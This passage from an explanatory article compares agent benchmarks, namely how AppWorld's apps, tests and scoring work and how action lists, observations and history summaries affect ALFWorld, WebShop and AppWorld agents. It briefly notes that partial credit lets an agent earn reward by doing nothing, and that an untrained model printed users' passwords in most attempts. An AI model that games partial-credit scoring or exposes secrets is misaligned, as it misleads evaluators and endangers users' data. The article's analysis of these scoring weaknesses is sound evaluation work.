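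Reinforcement learning raised the task score by 2.5 points but probably had little effect on the success rate. That rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%, a difference of two requests out of 500, and repeated trials of the imitation agent differed by more than that.

The agent did shop differently. The average episode shortened from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and the agent looked at fewer products and tried fewer searches. It got better at matching attributes, type and price, but its score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. Partial credit makes this a reasonable trade-off. In the sneaker example, a quick purchase in any colour earns three quarters of the reward, and the extra work of finding the right colour can add only the last quarter. But a purchase counts as a success only if it earns the full reward.

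## How does AppWorld work?

A WebShop agent can only search and click, while an AppWorld agent writes short Python programs on behalf of a fictitious person, called the *supervisor* in the standard prompt. The supervisor might ask how many playlists they have, or ask the agent to accept payment requests from coworkers. Under this prompt, the agent may not ask for clarification or confirmation.

### Apps, functions and access tokens

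*ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models in AppWorld, lists the nine apps as Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, Splitwise, Phone and FileSystem. Venmo is for payments between people, Splitwise for shared expenses and Todoist for to-do lists. All nine are simplified versions of the real services. They keep their data in 101 database tables with about 370,000 rows.

A bug in one of the apps could make a correct program fail. AppWorld therefore includes 1,780 tests for the apps, which cover 98% of the engine's code. These are separate from the tests that score agents.

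An agent can access the database only through the apps' APIs. Each call names the app, the function and its inputs, as in `apis.spotify.login(username=..., password=...)`. It returns a result that the program can store, print or pass to another function. The number of functions is usually given as 457, but *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives it as over 475.

Functions that deal with private data also need an *access token*, a string of characters that an app returns after a successful login. The program includes the token in later calls to prove that the user has logged in. Each token works for only one app, so a task that involves both Venmo and Phone usually takes two logins.

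Two helper apps support the other nine. The Supervisor app holds the user's addresses, payment cards and passwords, and has the function that closes a task. The ApiDocs app lets the agent search the documentation at three levels. One command lists the apps, another lists an app's functions with a line about each, and a third prints the full documentation of a single function. This gives each input's name and type, whether it is required, its default value and any limits, followed by the form of the result.

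### The Python session

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent reads the output of its code or, if a call went wrong, the Python error trace, which shows where and why the program stopped. An error trace is usually much more informative than ALFWorld's "Nothing happens".

The output normally contains only what the program prints, so an agent that fetches a list of songs without printing it can't read the list. Two runs can therefore reach the same point but show different text. This matters to researchers who merge runs by matching observations, as Wang and colleagues do.

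The session stays open for the whole task, and variables keep their values from one step to the next. An agent that stores an access token at step 4 can still use it at step 20.

The agent can use Python's standard library, except for functions that could affect the computer running the session, which are disabled. The prompt also forbids packages such as `spotipy`, which controls the real Spotify. Any file mentioned in a request is a file in the FileSystem app.

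Researchers set different step limits. *Skill-SD* (2026), which describes a training method, allowed 40 steps, *ProST* allowed its single agents 50, and Pu and colleagues allowed up to 100 in their final evaluation.

*Skill-SD* describes errors in AppWorld as generally recoverable through later calls. A misspelled function name or a missing input only uses up a step, but a call that works and does the wrong thing, such as sending money to the wrong person, is harder to recover from. The standard prompt includes an instruction to make sure everything is working before making a change that can't be reversed.

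### Counting playlists

*Neural Agent Compiler* (2026), *PEARL* (2026) and *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) all include the same solved task in their prompts, in which the user asks how many playlists they have in Spotify. The version below has shorter variable names and an invented count of 12 playlists.

1. **Find out what Spotify can do.** The agent runs `print(apis.api_docs.show_api_descriptions(app_name='spotify'))`. The output has one line for each function and includes `login` and `logout`.

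2. **Read how to log in.** The agent runs `print(apis.api_docs.show_api_doc(app_name='spotify', api_name='login'))`. The output is the documentation of the login function, which needs a username and a password. The prompt already contains the user's email address, which serves as the username, but not the password.

3. **Get the password.** The agent runs `passwords = apis.supervisor.show_account_passwords()` and prints the result. The output is a list of accounts with their passwords. In a similar example in *DRACO* (2026), another paper on training agents, the entry for Spotify has the password `dummy_spotify_pass`.

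4. **Log in.** The agent picks out the Spotify password and passes it to `apis.spotify.login` together with the email address. The output contains an access token, which the agent stores as `token`.

5. **Read how to list playlists.** The agent looks up the function `show_playlist_library` in the same way as the login function. According to the documentation, the function needs the access token and returns its results in pages. A page holds five playlists unless the program asks for more, and never more than 20.

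6. **Collect all the pages.** The agent runs a loop that requests one page after another until it gets an empty one:

   ```python
   playlists, page = [], 0
   while page < 10:
       batch = apis.spotify.show_playlist_library(
           access_token=token, page_index=page)
       if not batch:
           break
       playlists.extend(batch)
       page += 1
   print(len(playlists))
   ```

   The output is `12`.

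7. **Submit the answer.** The agent runs `apis.supervisor.complete_task(answer=len(playlists))`. In *DRACO*'s example, the reply to this call is "Marked the active task complete."

The agent uses results from earlier calls in later ones. It logs in with the password, requests the playlists with the token, and uses the list of playlists to answer. It can't skip ahead because it can't guess a password or a token.

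The easiest mistake here is to stop after the first page. The agent would then count only five playlists and get no error message, because the call worked. The loop needs four calls, which return five, five, two and zero playlists.

The loop in the solved example stops after ten pages, so it would report only 50 playlists for a user who has 60. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by giving its agent a loop with no page limit.

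Agents often fail to fetch all the data they need. *DRACO* used GPT-5.4 to write 21 criteria for good work in AppWorld, based on 720 attempts by an untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B. The criterion the model failed third most often was fetching all the necessary data, including later pages.

Logging in and submitting an answer are much the same in every task, and models learn them fairly easily. *ProST* found that small models trained in the ordinary way made more errors in the middle of a task than at the beginning or end. Its method therefore starts with the parts that are specific to each task and leaves logging in and submitting the answer until late in training.

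In the closing call, an answer has to be a bare name or number, such as `10`, not a sentence or the word "ten". If the user only asked for an action, the agent leaves the answer out. An agent that is sure it can't solve the task may close it with the status "fail", which *ProST* counts as a failure like any other.

### Tasks and test sets

AppWorld has 750 tasks, grouped into 250 *scenarios*. A scenario is a kind of request, and its three tasks are variants of that request. The task counts in the table come from *ProST*, and dividing each by three gives the number of scenarios.

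| Set | Tasks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 105 | 35 |
| Development | 60 | 20 |
| Normal test | 168 | 56 |
| Challenge test | 417 | 139 |
| All | 750 | 250 |

Researchers can't use all of the training tasks. *ProST* reports only 90 training and 57 development tasks in the downloaded version, and *Skill-SD* gives the same numbers, while Pu and colleagues count 90 and 60. Either way, AppWorld has far fewer tasks for an agent to learn from than ALFWorld, which has 3,553.

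According to *ProST*, an average task involves 1.8 apps and 9.8 API calls, and solving it takes about 50 lines of code. The number of calls is close to the average of 9.5 functions in *Position*. Both figures are probably the number of functions a solution uses rather than the number of times it calls them, since a loop like the one for playlists can call a single function many times.

*DRACO* mentions two tasks that are harder than counting playlists. In one, the user wants to follow every artist with an indie song in any of their playlists. The agent has to look up the genre of every song in those playlists, collect the artists of the indie songs and avoid following the same artist twice. It also has to leave out playlists that belong to other people.

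In one AppWorld task, the user wants to accept all pending Venmo payment requests from coworkers and friends. Venmo holds the requests, but the agent has to look in the Phone app's contacts to find out who the coworkers and friends are.

The normal test set uses the same apps as the training tasks. Every task in the challenge set uses at least one app that doesn't appear in training, and these tasks also require more API calls. An agent trained on Spotify and Venmo, for example, may have memorized their functions, but it has to read the documentation to use an unfamiliar app.

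All 750 requests contain enough information for the agent to finish without asking the user anything. Chen and colleagues describe such a task as an instruction, a starting state and an evaluation function, and their follow-up benchmark adds information that only the user knows. In one example, the user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" but bought several, so the agent has to ask which one. GPT-5.5 solved 41.8% of these modified tasks, and 78.1% when the researchers gave it the missing information in advance. Good performance on the original tasks is therefore little evidence that an agent knows when to ask.

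### Tests on the final state

Each AppWorld task has hand-written unit tests. They check only the final contents of the database, not the agent's code, so the agent can use any method that produces the right result. For example, it can accept Venmo requests one at a time or in a loop, and look up the contacts before or after the requests.

According to *Skill-SD*, the tests verify that the agent made the right changes "without undesired side effects". This is stricter than ALFWorld, where an agent could misplace other objects in the kitchen and still succeed as long as the mug ended up in the right place.

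In the Venmo task, suppose that five requests are pending, three from coworkers and friends and two from strangers. One check requires that the agent has accepted the three from coworkers and friends, and the other requires that it hasn't accepted anything else.

| What the agent did | Right requests accepted | No others accepted | Partial reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the three right ones | Pass | Pass | 1 | 1 |
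| Accepted all five | Pass | Fail | 0.5 | 0 |
| Accepted two of the right ones | Fail | Pass | 0.5 | 0 |
| Did nothing | Fail | Pass | 0.5 | 0 |

Without the second test, an agent could succeed by accepting every request, which in real life would cost the user money.

The last row shows a drawback of partial credit, which is that an agent can earn some by doing nothing, since it then causes no side effects. This may partly explain why, in *Skill-SD*, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 8.8% of the development tasks before training but had a completion rate (the partial-credit measure) of 39.1%. Some papers, including *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), report partial credit as their main result for AppWorld, so a published AppWorld score isn't always a success rate.

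The tests can't detect careless behaviour that doesn't change the database, so printing a password, for example, doesn't affect an agent's AppWorld score. One of *DRACO*'s 21 criteria is that an agent shouldn't print passwords or other secrets, and the untrained model broke this rule in 81.8% of its attempts. The solved example in *DRACO*'s prompt also prints the user's passwords, which probably makes the model more likely to print them.

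### All three variants

AppWorld measures success in two ways. *Task goal completion* is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every test. *Scenario goal completion* is the share of scenarios in which the agent passes every test in all three variants.

The stricter measure is meant to show whether an agent can handle a kind of request reliably. For example, an agent that reads only the first page of results would give the right answer for a user with four playlists and the wrong one for a user with 12. It would get credit for the first task but not for the scenario.

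If an agent solved each task with probability p, independently of the others, it would complete all three variants in a scenario with probability p³. Real agents do better than this. In a run reported in *DRACO*, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved 44.0% of the normal test tasks and completed 26.8% of the scenarios, compared with the 0.44³, or about 8.5%, that the formula would give.

The model gpt-oss-120b solved 74 of the 168 tasks. Of these, 45 were in the 15 scenarios that it completed, so its successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, as one would expect if some kinds of request are easier than others. But the other 29, more than a third of the tasks it solved, were in scenarios where it failed at least one variant.

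### The results of 2024

When AppWorld came out in 2024, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, solved 48.8% of the normal test tasks, according to *ProST*. It scored about 30% on the challenge set, according to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, a page that collects benchmark results. These figures are now out of date, since Claude Opus 4.7 solved 93.5% of the normal tasks in *DRACO*'s 2026 comparison.

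The challenge set uses apps that don't appear in the training tasks, but its tasks must also be harder in themselves. GPT-4o worked from a prompt and hadn't trained on those training tasks, so unfamiliar apps can't be the main reason it scored lower on the challenge set.

Their length is probably part of the reason. Pu and colleagues tested their trained model with a limit of 50 steps, then again with 100 steps and almost twice as much text. The higher limits raised its average success rate from 79.5% to 83.2% on the normal set, but from 54.6% to 66.1% on the challenge set. Under the lower limits, the model had evidently been running out of steps or text on many challenge tasks it could solve.

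## How does choosing an action from a list differ from writing one?

At the start of the ALFWorld game about a mug and a desk, a list of all the valid commands has 20 entries. Nobody could list all the Python programs that an AppWorld agent might write. An agent that picks from a list only has to recognise a good action, while one that writes a *free-form action* must also know which actions exist and how to spell them.

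### What "discrete" means for text

Actions chosen from a list are sometimes called "discrete", and written ones "continuous" or "open-ended". "Open-ended" is fair, but "continuous" is misleading because text is discrete too. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L different strings of L tokens, so a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, which is finite but far too many to list.

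The relevant difference is between choosing from a short list and writing an action when there are too many possible actions to list. Embeddings, the rows of numbers that represent text inside a model, are continuous because each number can change by any small amount, but none of the three environments accepts an embedding as an action.

Text-game researchers faced this problem before they used large language models. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language* (2021) describes an approach between the two, in which the agent picks a command template and then fills it in. The survey counts ready-made lists of commands as a "handicap", a restriction that makes a game easier for the agent.

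### How many actions there are at one step

ALFWorld's commands consist of a verb and one or two names, so a program can list every combination. For example, a room with 30 objects and 20 receptacles would have 600 versions of each command that names one object and one receptacle, or 3,000 for "take", "put", "clean", "heat" and "cool" together. Shridhar and colleagues found thousands of such commands per step in some rooms. Few of them work at any given moment, and *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) makes the same observation about text games in general.

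In WebShop, an agent writes its own search queries but chooses buttons from a list. Yao and colleagues describe the number of possible searches as infinite, which is strictly true only if a query can be any length.

In AppWorld, an action can be any Python program within the harness's length limit. Wang and colleagues set that limit at 512 tokens per reply, and Ma and colleagues set it at 1,024.

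| Environment | What the agent supplies | Possible actions at one step | Can a harness list the valid ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | A verb and names | Up to thousands of combinations, few of them valid | Yes |
| WebShop, search page | A query | Any text | No |
| WebShop, other pages | A button | The buttons on the page | Yes |
| AppWorld | A Python program | Any program within the length limit | No |

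### Scoring candidates or writing tokens

WebShop's first trained agents used one method for clicking and another for searching. For clicks, the BERT model read the page o and gave each button a a score S(o, a). A formula called the softmax then turned the scores into probabilities:

π(a | o) = exp S(o, a) / Σ exp S(o, a′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the buttons a′ on the page. Only these buttons get a probability, so this agent can't make an invalid click, though it can still click the wrong button.

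An agent that writes an action produces it token by token. The probability of the whole action is a product, where c is everything the model has read and w₁ to w_L are the tokens:

π(a | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(w_L | c, w₁, …, w_L₋₁)

A single wrong token can make a written action invalid. If a model got each token of a ten-token command right 95% of the time, about 60% of its commands would be correct.

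Shridhar and colleagues first tried the easier method in ALFWorld, letting agents choose from lists of candidate commands supplied by the game engine. The agents quickly overfitted, learning the training games too closely to cope with others. They didn't learn what objects are for or what has to happen before an action. When the researchers moved them to the robot simulator, where no text engine supplies a list, the agents completed no tasks. Drawing up lists for the simulator would have required hand-written rules full of common-sense knowledge, and choosing among thousands of filled-in templates proved infeasible.

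The remaining option was to write commands token by token, and reinforcement learning failed at this. The team estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at 7.02 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This equals (1/20,700)¹⁰ for a vocabulary of about 20,700 tokens, so the estimate seems to assume that only one string is valid and that every token is equally likely. With 20 valid commands of that length, the chance would still be only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴².

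BUTLER, the ALFWorld agent eventually trained by imitation, could either choose each token from its vocabulary or copy it from the text it had read. The opening description, which names every receptacle in the room, stayed in its input throughout the game. The researchers found that this helped it write receptacle names correctly in unfamiliar rooms.

WebShop avoided the problem by having the agent choose its search queries from a list. During reinforcement learning, a frozen BART model supplied ten queries and the agent picked one, just as it picked buttons, so it couldn't learn to write a better one. BART had learned from 1,421 pairs of requests and human search queries. It saw only the request, so it couldn't reword a query after poor search results, as the human shopper with the blackout shades did.

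This restriction probably reduced the agent's success rate only slightly at the time. Yao and colleagues tested different queries with the program that knew the hidden answers. It succeeded on 84.2% of requests with BART's top query and on 87.8% with the last query that human experts wrote. The real agents succeeded on less than 30% with BART's queries, so most of their failures came from choosing badly after the search.

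### What pretrained language models changed

Pretraining on large amounts of text makes a model far more likely to write common English phrases, such as "open the drawer", than random strings of tokens. Some of its attempts therefore succeed, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce.

Understanding language also helps with choosing. When Yao and colleagues trained WebShop's clicking model from scratch instead of from pretrained BERT, their imitation agent's success rate fell by nearly two thirds. But even with pretrained BERT, an agent trained only by reinforcement learning, with no human examples to imitate, did worse than the fixed rule of buying the first result.

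Larger models can write fluent commands, but these may still be invalid. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a trained agent that wrote "go to coffee table 1" in a game where the object's name was "coffeetable 1". ALFWorld doesn't accept the agent's version, even though an English speaker would.

Exploration remains difficult when the possible actions can't be listed. *VLM Q-Learning* (2025), a paper on training models that read both images and text, notes that sampling random tokens is unlikely to produce valid behaviour. One remedy is to pick a random action from those the environment accepts and put it into words. The paper says this isn't practical in BrowserGym, a web-browsing environment, because an action there may need free text or the identifier of a page element. The same problem applies to AppWorld, where a random program would almost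 never do anything useful.

### What the list does for the model

Many current harnesses list the *admissible actions*, those valid at that moment, in the prompt. Wang and colleagues do this for ALFWorld and WebShop and instruct the model to choose one. Unlike the BERT agent, the model still writes its choice token by token, so it can misspell a command or invent one that isn't on the list.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, measured how much the list of actions matters in ALFWorld. They ran the small model Qwen2.5-7B with two prompts, one that included the list and one that only explained the command format. They also tested three trained versions of the model. Two were trained to predict the next observation, one on the true observations and the other on observations from different steps. The third was trained with random rewards.

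| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Success with list | Success without list | Failed actions with list | Failed actions without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.5% | 0.02% | 63.3% | 98.4% |
| Trained on true observations | 37.3% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 65.3% |
| Trained on mismatched observations | 34.6% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 49.6% |
| Trained with random rewards | 30.4% | 14.3% | 19.5% | 55.7% |

Without the list, the untrained model almost never got a command accepted. Given 64 attempts at each task, it solved 1.1% of them at least once, compared with 56.2% with the list. The high failure rate with the list shows that printing valid commands doesn't ensure that a model uses them.

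The list also affects which training method looks best. The model trained on true observations had the highest success rate with the list, but the lowest of the three trained models without it. Accurate predictions may help an agent select an action, but they didn't help it write one in this experiment, and testing only with the list would not have shown this.

Seeing the options may also encourage a model to compare them. In a sample of 300 steps per condition, the untrained model considered several possible actions in 7.7% of steps with the list and 1.0% without it.

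Tic-tac-toe shows a similar effect with much simpler actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), removing the legal moves from the prompt lowered a trained model's average return from 0.75 to 0.45. The paper attributes the drop to the model struggling to tell which moves are legal. A player has at most nine moves to choose from, so an agent can evidently need a list of legal moves even when there are very few.

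Chen and Chen also removed the list from ALFWorld, for two untrained Qwen models and four trained ones. None of the six solved any games, which Chen and Chen attribute to wrong names like "coffee table 1". The four trained models had always had a list during training, so the unfamiliar prompt may have contributed to their failure, but that wouldn't explain why Che and colleagues' untrained model failed almost completely.

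Both experiments used small models. In the ReAct experiments, the much larger PaLM-540B learned how to word actions from the solved episodes in its prompt rather than from a list.

### What the list reveals about the room

ALFWorld's list contains information about the state of the game as well as the right names. When "heat potato 1 with microwave 1" is listed, the agent doesn't have to check whether it is carrying the potato and standing at the microwave. "Take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is listed only if the agent is at cabinet 4 and the bowl is there to take.

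To test how much this information helps, Chen and Chen wrote a simple program that ignores the observations. It visits places in a fixed order, starting with those where the object was most common in the training games. At each stop, it looks in the list for a command to take the object. Once it has the object, it follows a standard plan for the type of chore. This program solved all 134 games in unseen rooms. Its success rate fell to 18.7% when the researchers added false "take" commands for the object at every location.

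They then ran a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), a refinement of GRPO, under the same kinds of interference. It normally solved 91.8% of the unseen games. It still solved 74.6% with every observation blanked out, and 83.6% with the false commands but normal observations. With both changes, it solved only 23.9%. The agent seems to have used both the observations and the listed commands, and could often solve a game with only one of them reliable. However, the false commands never occurred in training, so part of the drop may be due to their unfamiliarity.

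Chen and Chen also tested single decisions. They edited the observation or the list so that a different action became correct, and measured how much the probability of the relevant action changed. A score of 1 means that the model followed the edit completely, and 0 means that it ignored the edit. The 7B model scored 0.50 for edits to the observation and 0.25 for edits to the list, while a smaller GiGPO model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.24 and 0.44. Two agents with good success rates can therefore rely on different parts of the prompt.

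In WebShop, a list of buttons reveals much less, because the buttons are already on the page. A human shopper sees the same size and colour options. On the search page, a list can at most confirm that searching is possible.

The closest thing AppWorld has to a list of actions is its documentation, but the agent still has to find the right values and combine function calls into a program. The documentation also doesn't change with the state of the apps, so it lists a function for accepting payment requests even when no requests are waiting.

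Whether a list makes a test unrealistic depends on the setting. Real websites show their buttons, and Chen and Chen accept that relying on a list can be harmless in practice, but a household robot isn't given a list of valid actions. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023) explains that some text-game software finds the valid commands by trying thousands at each step, which doesn't work where simulation is resource-intensive or a wrong action could do damage, as with a real robot.

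### Programs as actions

An ALFWorld agent that wants to search six drawers has to go to each one and open it, reading a reply after every command. It can't write "open the drawers one by one until a cloth turns up" as a single action. An AppWorld agent can write that kind of instruction as an ordinary loop. The program for counting playlists called a function four times within one step, and its code determined when to stop.

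An agent therefore does much more per step in AppWorld. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4-mini took an average of 15.9 steps per AppWorld attempt and 33.2 per ALFWorld attempt, although an AppWorld task can require dozens of lines of code. These averages somewhat exaggerate the difference, because failed ALFWorld attempts often ran close to the 50-step limit.

However, the model can't read intermediate results and change its plan while a loop runs. An agent that accepts payment requests one at a time can catch a misreading of the task after the first request. If it writes a loop with the same mistake, it may accept every request before it sees any output.

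The environments also differ in which part of an action best shows what the agent is trying to do. In ALFWorld, roughly half of all steps are "go to" commands, so the destination is more informative than the verb. In AppWorld, where agents call around 200 distinct functions, a function's name usually makes its purpose clear.

Ma and colleagues tested this by measuring how consistently an agent acted in the same situation over ten attempts, and whether greater consistency went with success. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen unsolved one. For GPT-5.4-mini in ALFWorld, AUROC was 0.907 when two actions had to match in full and 0.807 when only their verbs had to match. In AppWorld, ignoring the inputs made little difference, raising AUROC by at most 0.011 for any of the three models.

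### Kinds of invalid action

*RewardFlow* distinguishes two ways a reply can fail. The harness may be unable to find an action in the model's text, or it may find one that the environment can't carry out at that moment. Many harnesses prompt the model to put its action between special tags so that a program can extract it more easily. For AppWorld, Wang and colleagues instead prompt the model for bare code, with any thoughts written as comments, so an ordinary English sentence before the code would break the program.

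| Environment | Example of an invalid action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Going to cabinet 1 when already there | "Nothing happens", and the room stays the same |
| WebShop | Clicking a button that isn't on the page | The agent can stay on the same page |
| AppWorld | Calling a function without a required input | An error trace, but earlier lines may have taken effect |

The ALFWorld example comes from a rollout in *RewardFlow*. The agent went to cabinet 1, read that it was closed and wrote "go to cabinet 1" again. After the environment returned "Nothing happens", the agent opened the cabinet and continued. The mistake wasted one step, and an agent choosing strictly from the admissible actions couldn't have made it.

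AppWorld is the only one of the three where an action can fail halfway. Suppose a program tries to accept five payment requests and stops with an error at the third. The first two payments have already gone through, so running the corrected program from the beginning could cause more errors or repeat an action that should happen only once. The agent has to work out which changes the failed program made before it tries again.

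Some researchers discourage invalid actions during training by adding a small penalty to the environment's own reward. Wang and colleagues gave 10 points for a success, nothing for a failure and −0.1 for each invalid action, in all three environments. Ten invalid actions therefore reduce a successful agent's reward by only a tenth. Failed attempts earn no other points, so the penalties let the training algorithm distinguish a failure with only valid actions from one with many invalid ones.

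## What does the agent see after each action, and what must it remember?

In all three environments, the agent sees the world only through the text returned after each action. If an AppWorld program stops halfway, for example, the agent has to work out from that text what has already changed. The text usually describes a small part of the world, so the agent has to rely on earlier observations for the rest, if the harness has kept them.

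### Three kinds of text

An ALFWorld agent at a fridge may read "The fridge 1 is open. In it, you see nothing." Shridhar and colleagues list only 16 templates for such replies, plus the message for failed commands, so the wording is predictable. A WebShop agent sees a page of text with its buttons. The layout is regular, but the wording varies because sellers wrote the product titles and descriptions. An AppWorld agent sees whatever its code printed, which can be a single number or pages of documentation, or an error trace.

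The prompt limits that Wang and colleagues set for their agents give a rough idea of the difference in length:

| Environment | What comes back | Prompt limit | Typical irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | A sentence or two from a template | 2,048 tokens | Objects the task doesn't need |
| WebShop | A simplified page with its buttons | 4,096 tokens | Sellers' keywords, unsuitable products |
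| AppWorld | Printed output or an error trace | 13,000 tokens | Unneeded functions and records |

These limits apply to the whole prompt, including instructions and recent steps. The AppWorld prompt also includes a worked example and a long list of rules, so its observations aren't necessarily six times as long as ALFWorld's.

ALFWorld's text contains so little irrelevant detail that Wang and colleagues had to add some for an experiment, inserting sentences about outside noise and electromagnetic interference into every observation. WebShop and AppWorld agents already have to pick out the relevant details from much longer texts.

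Besides listing the valid actions, harnesses can also change what the agent reads by shortening it. The WebShop harness in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) cuts the current page off at 5,000 characters and the history at 1,800, so a single page can take up more space than the whole history.

### What each text leaves out

ALFWorld's replies leave out what is inside closed containers and in other parts of the room. They also don't include a running record of what the agent has done to an object. After "heat potato 1 with microwave 1", the agent receives a confirmation, but the inventory command later shows only that it is carrying potato 1. If the harness has dropped the confirmation from the agent's context by then, the agent can use "examine", which shows whether an object is hot, cold or clean. This takes a step, and the agent has to choose to do it.

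In WebShop, the customer's request stays visible, but the agent never sees a list of the attributes used for the reward. It has to infer from the seller's text whether a product is waterproof, for example. It can't see the options and full descriptions of products it hasn't opened. Once it leaves a product page, that page's price and options disappear from the current observation, so the agent must remember them to compare two products.

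AppWorld hides the most, since the agent sees only the app data it chooses to print. Suppose it has stored 300 songs in the variable `songs`. Then `print(len(songs))` shows only the number 300, while `print(songs)` may fill thousands of tokens with titles, artists and dates. An agent that prints too little may miss a mistake, such as having fetched only the first page of results. Printing too much may make the useful details hard to find or push earlier steps out of the prompt.

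The Python session serves as a second memory, because its variables persist even if the code that created them is no longer in the prompt. But the next observation doesn't list them, so an agent that has forgotten which variable holds its access token will probably have to log in again.

### Loops and early experiments with memory

Without memory, an agent can get stuck in a loop. Suppose a WebShop agent reads only the current page and always clicks the button it rates highest. If it returns to a page in the same state, it will repeat its previous clicks until it runs out of steps. Yao and colleagues warn of agents bouncing between pages like this. They had their imitation agent pick buttons at random, with higher-rated buttons more likely. Random choice can break a loop, but the agent still doesn't know which products it has rejected.

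Human shoppers in WebShop remember products they have already seen. One of them, looking for a hand-painted pillow cover, examined several products, then went back to the first and bought it, earning the full reward after 17 actions. The agent trained with reinforcement learning searched once, bought the first product it opened and earned a reward of 0.25.

However, the imitation agent's task score fell slightly, from 59.9 to 57.3, when Yao and colleagues added one past observation and its last five actions to its input. They concluded that using past information would take more advanced techniques. The agent may also have had too little training data to learn which parts of the longer input mattered, since it learned to click from only 9,558 human choices.

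BUTLER, the first ALFWorld agent, always kept the opening description of the room and had two other kinds of memory. A queue held the most recent observations, five by default, and skipped duplicates. A recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size set of numbers after each step, kept a compressed record of the game so far.

Shridhar and colleagues varied the queue's length and trained versions of BUTLER without the opening description or the recurrent network. The description helped in unseen rooms but may have been unnecessary in seen ones, presumably because BUTLER had learned the names of their furniture in training. The recurrent network was particularly helpful in seen rooms, which the researchers attributed to the value of tracking where objects are.

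They also trained an agent that received no feedback, in words or images. It completed no tasks in the robot simulator, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing sequences of actions. Chen and Chen's program could work without observations in the text version only because it had the list of admissible actions.

### Letting a program take notes

Because ALFWorld's replies follow templates, ordinary code can turn them into notes. *RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that records the agent's location, the object it is holding, what it found in each place, which places it hasn't visited and which operations it has completed. These notes contain nearly everything that a single ALFWorld observation leaves out. The code writes them using only the text the agent has received, not the game's hidden state.

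The researchers tested the notes with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model they had trained to copy a successful agent's commands. With the notes, it solved all 134 unseen games and all 140 seen ones, compared with 90.5% and 97.1% without them. The notes therefore helped more in unfamiliar rooms, although even this small model solved most games without them.

With the notes but no list of admissible actions, the model still solved all but one of the unseen games (99.3%). The untrained Qwen model that Che and colleagues tested almost never succeeded without the list. Training a model to write commands and giving it the names of the furniture can apparently make up for the missing list.

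*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) uses similar notes to catch invalid actions in both ALFWorld and WebShop. Its harness rebuilds a graph of the objects and relations the agent has seen so far. Before the agent acts, small Python programs check the proposed action against the graph and the current observation. If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and can revise its action. A language model writes these checks by comparing failed and successful actions from 50 training tasks, and the harness discards any check that would have blocked a successful action.

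When the harness keeps notes of this kind, the model has less to remember. Solving every ALFWorld game with such notes therefore doesn't show that a model can keep track of a room by itself.

### Shortening the history in AppWorld

It would be much harder to write a similar note-taking program for AppWorld, where the agent decides what its output looks like. The simplest alternative is to keep the whole history, but this quickly becomes expensive. If each step adds m tokens and the harness removes nothing, then over T steps the model reads

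m + 2m + … + Tm = m × T(T + 1) / 2

tokens of history. At 500 tokens per step, this comes to 27,500 tokens for ten steps and 105,000 for twenty, so doubling the length of an episode almost quadruples the amount of reading.

Many harnesses therefore shorten the history once it reaches a certain length. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), for example, the harness keeps the user's first message and the latest action with its result, and condenses everything in between. But losing a single detail, such as the name of a function's input, can stall the rest of the task.

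*ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of shortening the history on AppWorld's 168 normal test tasks. The agent was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The same model wrote the summaries whenever the history exceeded a set length, and a limit of 4,096 tokens worked well. The table gives separate results for the 57 tasks labelled easy in AppWorld and the 63 labelled hard.

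| What the agent kept | Success, all tasks | Success, easy | Success, hard | Average steps | Largest prompt (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 56.0% | 80.7% | 39.7% | 16.1 | 9,930 |
| Most recent steps | 45.8% | 84.2% | 15.9% | 28.5 | 6,730 |
| Past steps most similar to the present one | 27.4% | 61.4% | 7.9% | 33.2 | 8,390 |
| Summary, general instructions | 43.5% | 66.7% | 23.8% | 24.0 | 6,930 |
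| Summary, tuned instructions | 56.5% | 86.0% | 30.2% | 22.8 | 7,330 |

Keeping only the most recent steps did not reduce the agent's successes on easy tasks, but it cut them by more than half on hard ones. The agent also needed far more steps, probably because it had to look up information it had already seen. Selecting past steps by similarity worked worst. An agent that is about to send a payment may need an access token from a much earlier login, and the text of the two steps has little in common.

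To tune the summary instructions, the researchers ran the training tasks with and without summaries. They collected the tasks that the agent solved only with its full history, and had another model, o3, identify what the summaries had lost and rewrite the instructions. This raised the success rate from 43.5% to 51.2%. In a second round, intended to shorten the summaries, o3 looked at successful attempts and identified which information the agent had used. The largest prompt didn't shrink, but the success rate rose to 56.5%.

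The agent solved 95 tasks with tuned summaries and 94 with its full history. With the summaries it solved only 19 of the hard tasks, compared with 25, but it made up the difference on easier ones. A gap of six tasks is small, but even the best summaries seem to have lost something the agent needed in the hard tasks, where it had the most to remember.

Shortening individual observations carried a similar risk. When a model condensed long outputs under general instructions, the agent's success rate fell to 42.3%. It rose to 53.6% with tuned instructions, still slightly below the rate with unedited outputs.

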